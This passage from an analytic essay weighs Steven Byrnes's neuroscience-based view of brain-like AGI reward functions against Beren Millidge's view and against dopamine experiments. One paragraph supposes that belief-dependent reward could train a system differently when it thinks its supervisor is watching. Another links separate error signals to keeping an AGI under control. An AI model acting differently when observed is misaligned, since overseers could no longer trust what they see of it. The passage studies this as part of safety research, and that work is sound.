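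He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting and sociability, and others that drive aggression. This is good evidence that some kindness has innate roots. It is weaker evidence that abstract human ideals do too, and nobody has traced the connection.

His philosophical argument is that the cortex on its own learns only what is the case, and that, as David Hume argued, nobody can derive what ought to be from that alone. But Hume's point is about reasoning, and a brain might come to want something in other ways, such as through repetition or imitation. Whether it does is an empirical question.

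Beren Millidge holds the rival view that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn without reward, much as they learn the rest of a language. On this view, a child learns the idea of fairness from what people say, and the reward circuits have little effect on the idea's content.

Byrnes can accept part of this, since he also thinks people learn concepts by prediction. He and Millidge disagree about what makes a concept matter to someone. The nearest thing to a test in animals is sensory preconditioning, in which rats learned that one sound followed another before either had been paired with food. This supports Millidge's view of how knowledge forms. But the rats acted on that knowledge only after food had followed the second sound, as Byrnes's account of motivation would suggest. Because rats have no language, these experiments cannot show whether words alone can create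 a motive.

Byrnes says the few high-functioning sociopaths he has known understood the world and language perfectly well. If knowing what people mean by kindness were enough to value it, they should have valued it. He thinks they didn't because they lacked social instincts. These are personal impressions of a few people, and Millidge could reply that a sociopath attaches different associations to the same words. Such cases are still a better test than heritability, because they separate understanding a value from caring about it.

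The value-free habits do not clearly refute Byrnes here, because it is unclear whether a habit is a desire. The mice didn't seek out the dopamine stimulation that strengthened their turns, and as far as anyone could tell, it didn't make the turns pleasant. They do contradict his account of how habits form, though. He says that with enough practice, positive valence travels back from the candy to the act of walking to the shelf, so that the walk becomes appealing in itself. If the shelf stays empty, that valence should fade, whereas a value-free habit would persist.

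### What programmers would put in the slot

Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to include a reward function, which the programmers can write however they like. *Two subsystems* sorts the drives they might include by whether the system needs them. Curiosity may be essential, at least early in training, because a system that knows nothing has to be drawn towards things worth learning about. Social instincts are not essential, since sociopaths are intelligent without some of them. The reward function could also include drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects programmers to use drives like that by default, because nobody has worked out how human social instincts work. He also lists a drive to do whatever the supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write one.

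Evidence about dopamine can't confirm that future engineers will build a system this way, and Byrnes's claim applies only to AGI that resembles the brain. He regards large language models as a different kind of system because they get most of their abilities by imitating text. The evidence can show how much the contents of the slot would determine. Textbooks usually define reward by the state of the world and the action taken. Byrnes says that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking, and the experiments on beliefs are consistent with this for the teaching signal. The same reward code could therefore train a system differently depending on whether it thinks its supervisor is watching.

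According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a core claim of Byrnes's programme is that the adult learning system is too complicated to understand directly, so researchers should concentrate on the steering circuits. He now also wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. If learned beliefs shape the training signal, a complete list of innate rewards would not be enough to predict what a particular brain will learn. Researchers would also need to know at least some of its beliefs, which Byrnes hopes to avoid having to decode.

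The number of signals matters too. In 2021 Byrnes noted that programmers could send different errors to different parts of an AGI, and wondered whether some arrangement would help keep it under control. Mice provide a biological example, with separate dopamine systems for threat and reward. Those whose threat system had lost its dopamine reached the water more often despite the monster, but still ran home when it lunged. Damage to one signal can therefore leave an animal competent and motivated but less cautious.

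Byrnes advises anyone planning an AGI's early training to mostly forget about its "childhood environment". He expects the system to keep learning after its release and to settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world, as children do when they move away from their parents. Value-free habits are a reason to doubt this, since monkeys keep links between objects and responses for more than 100 days without reward. A system that copied this part of the brain might keep some of its early training, good or bad, for a long time.
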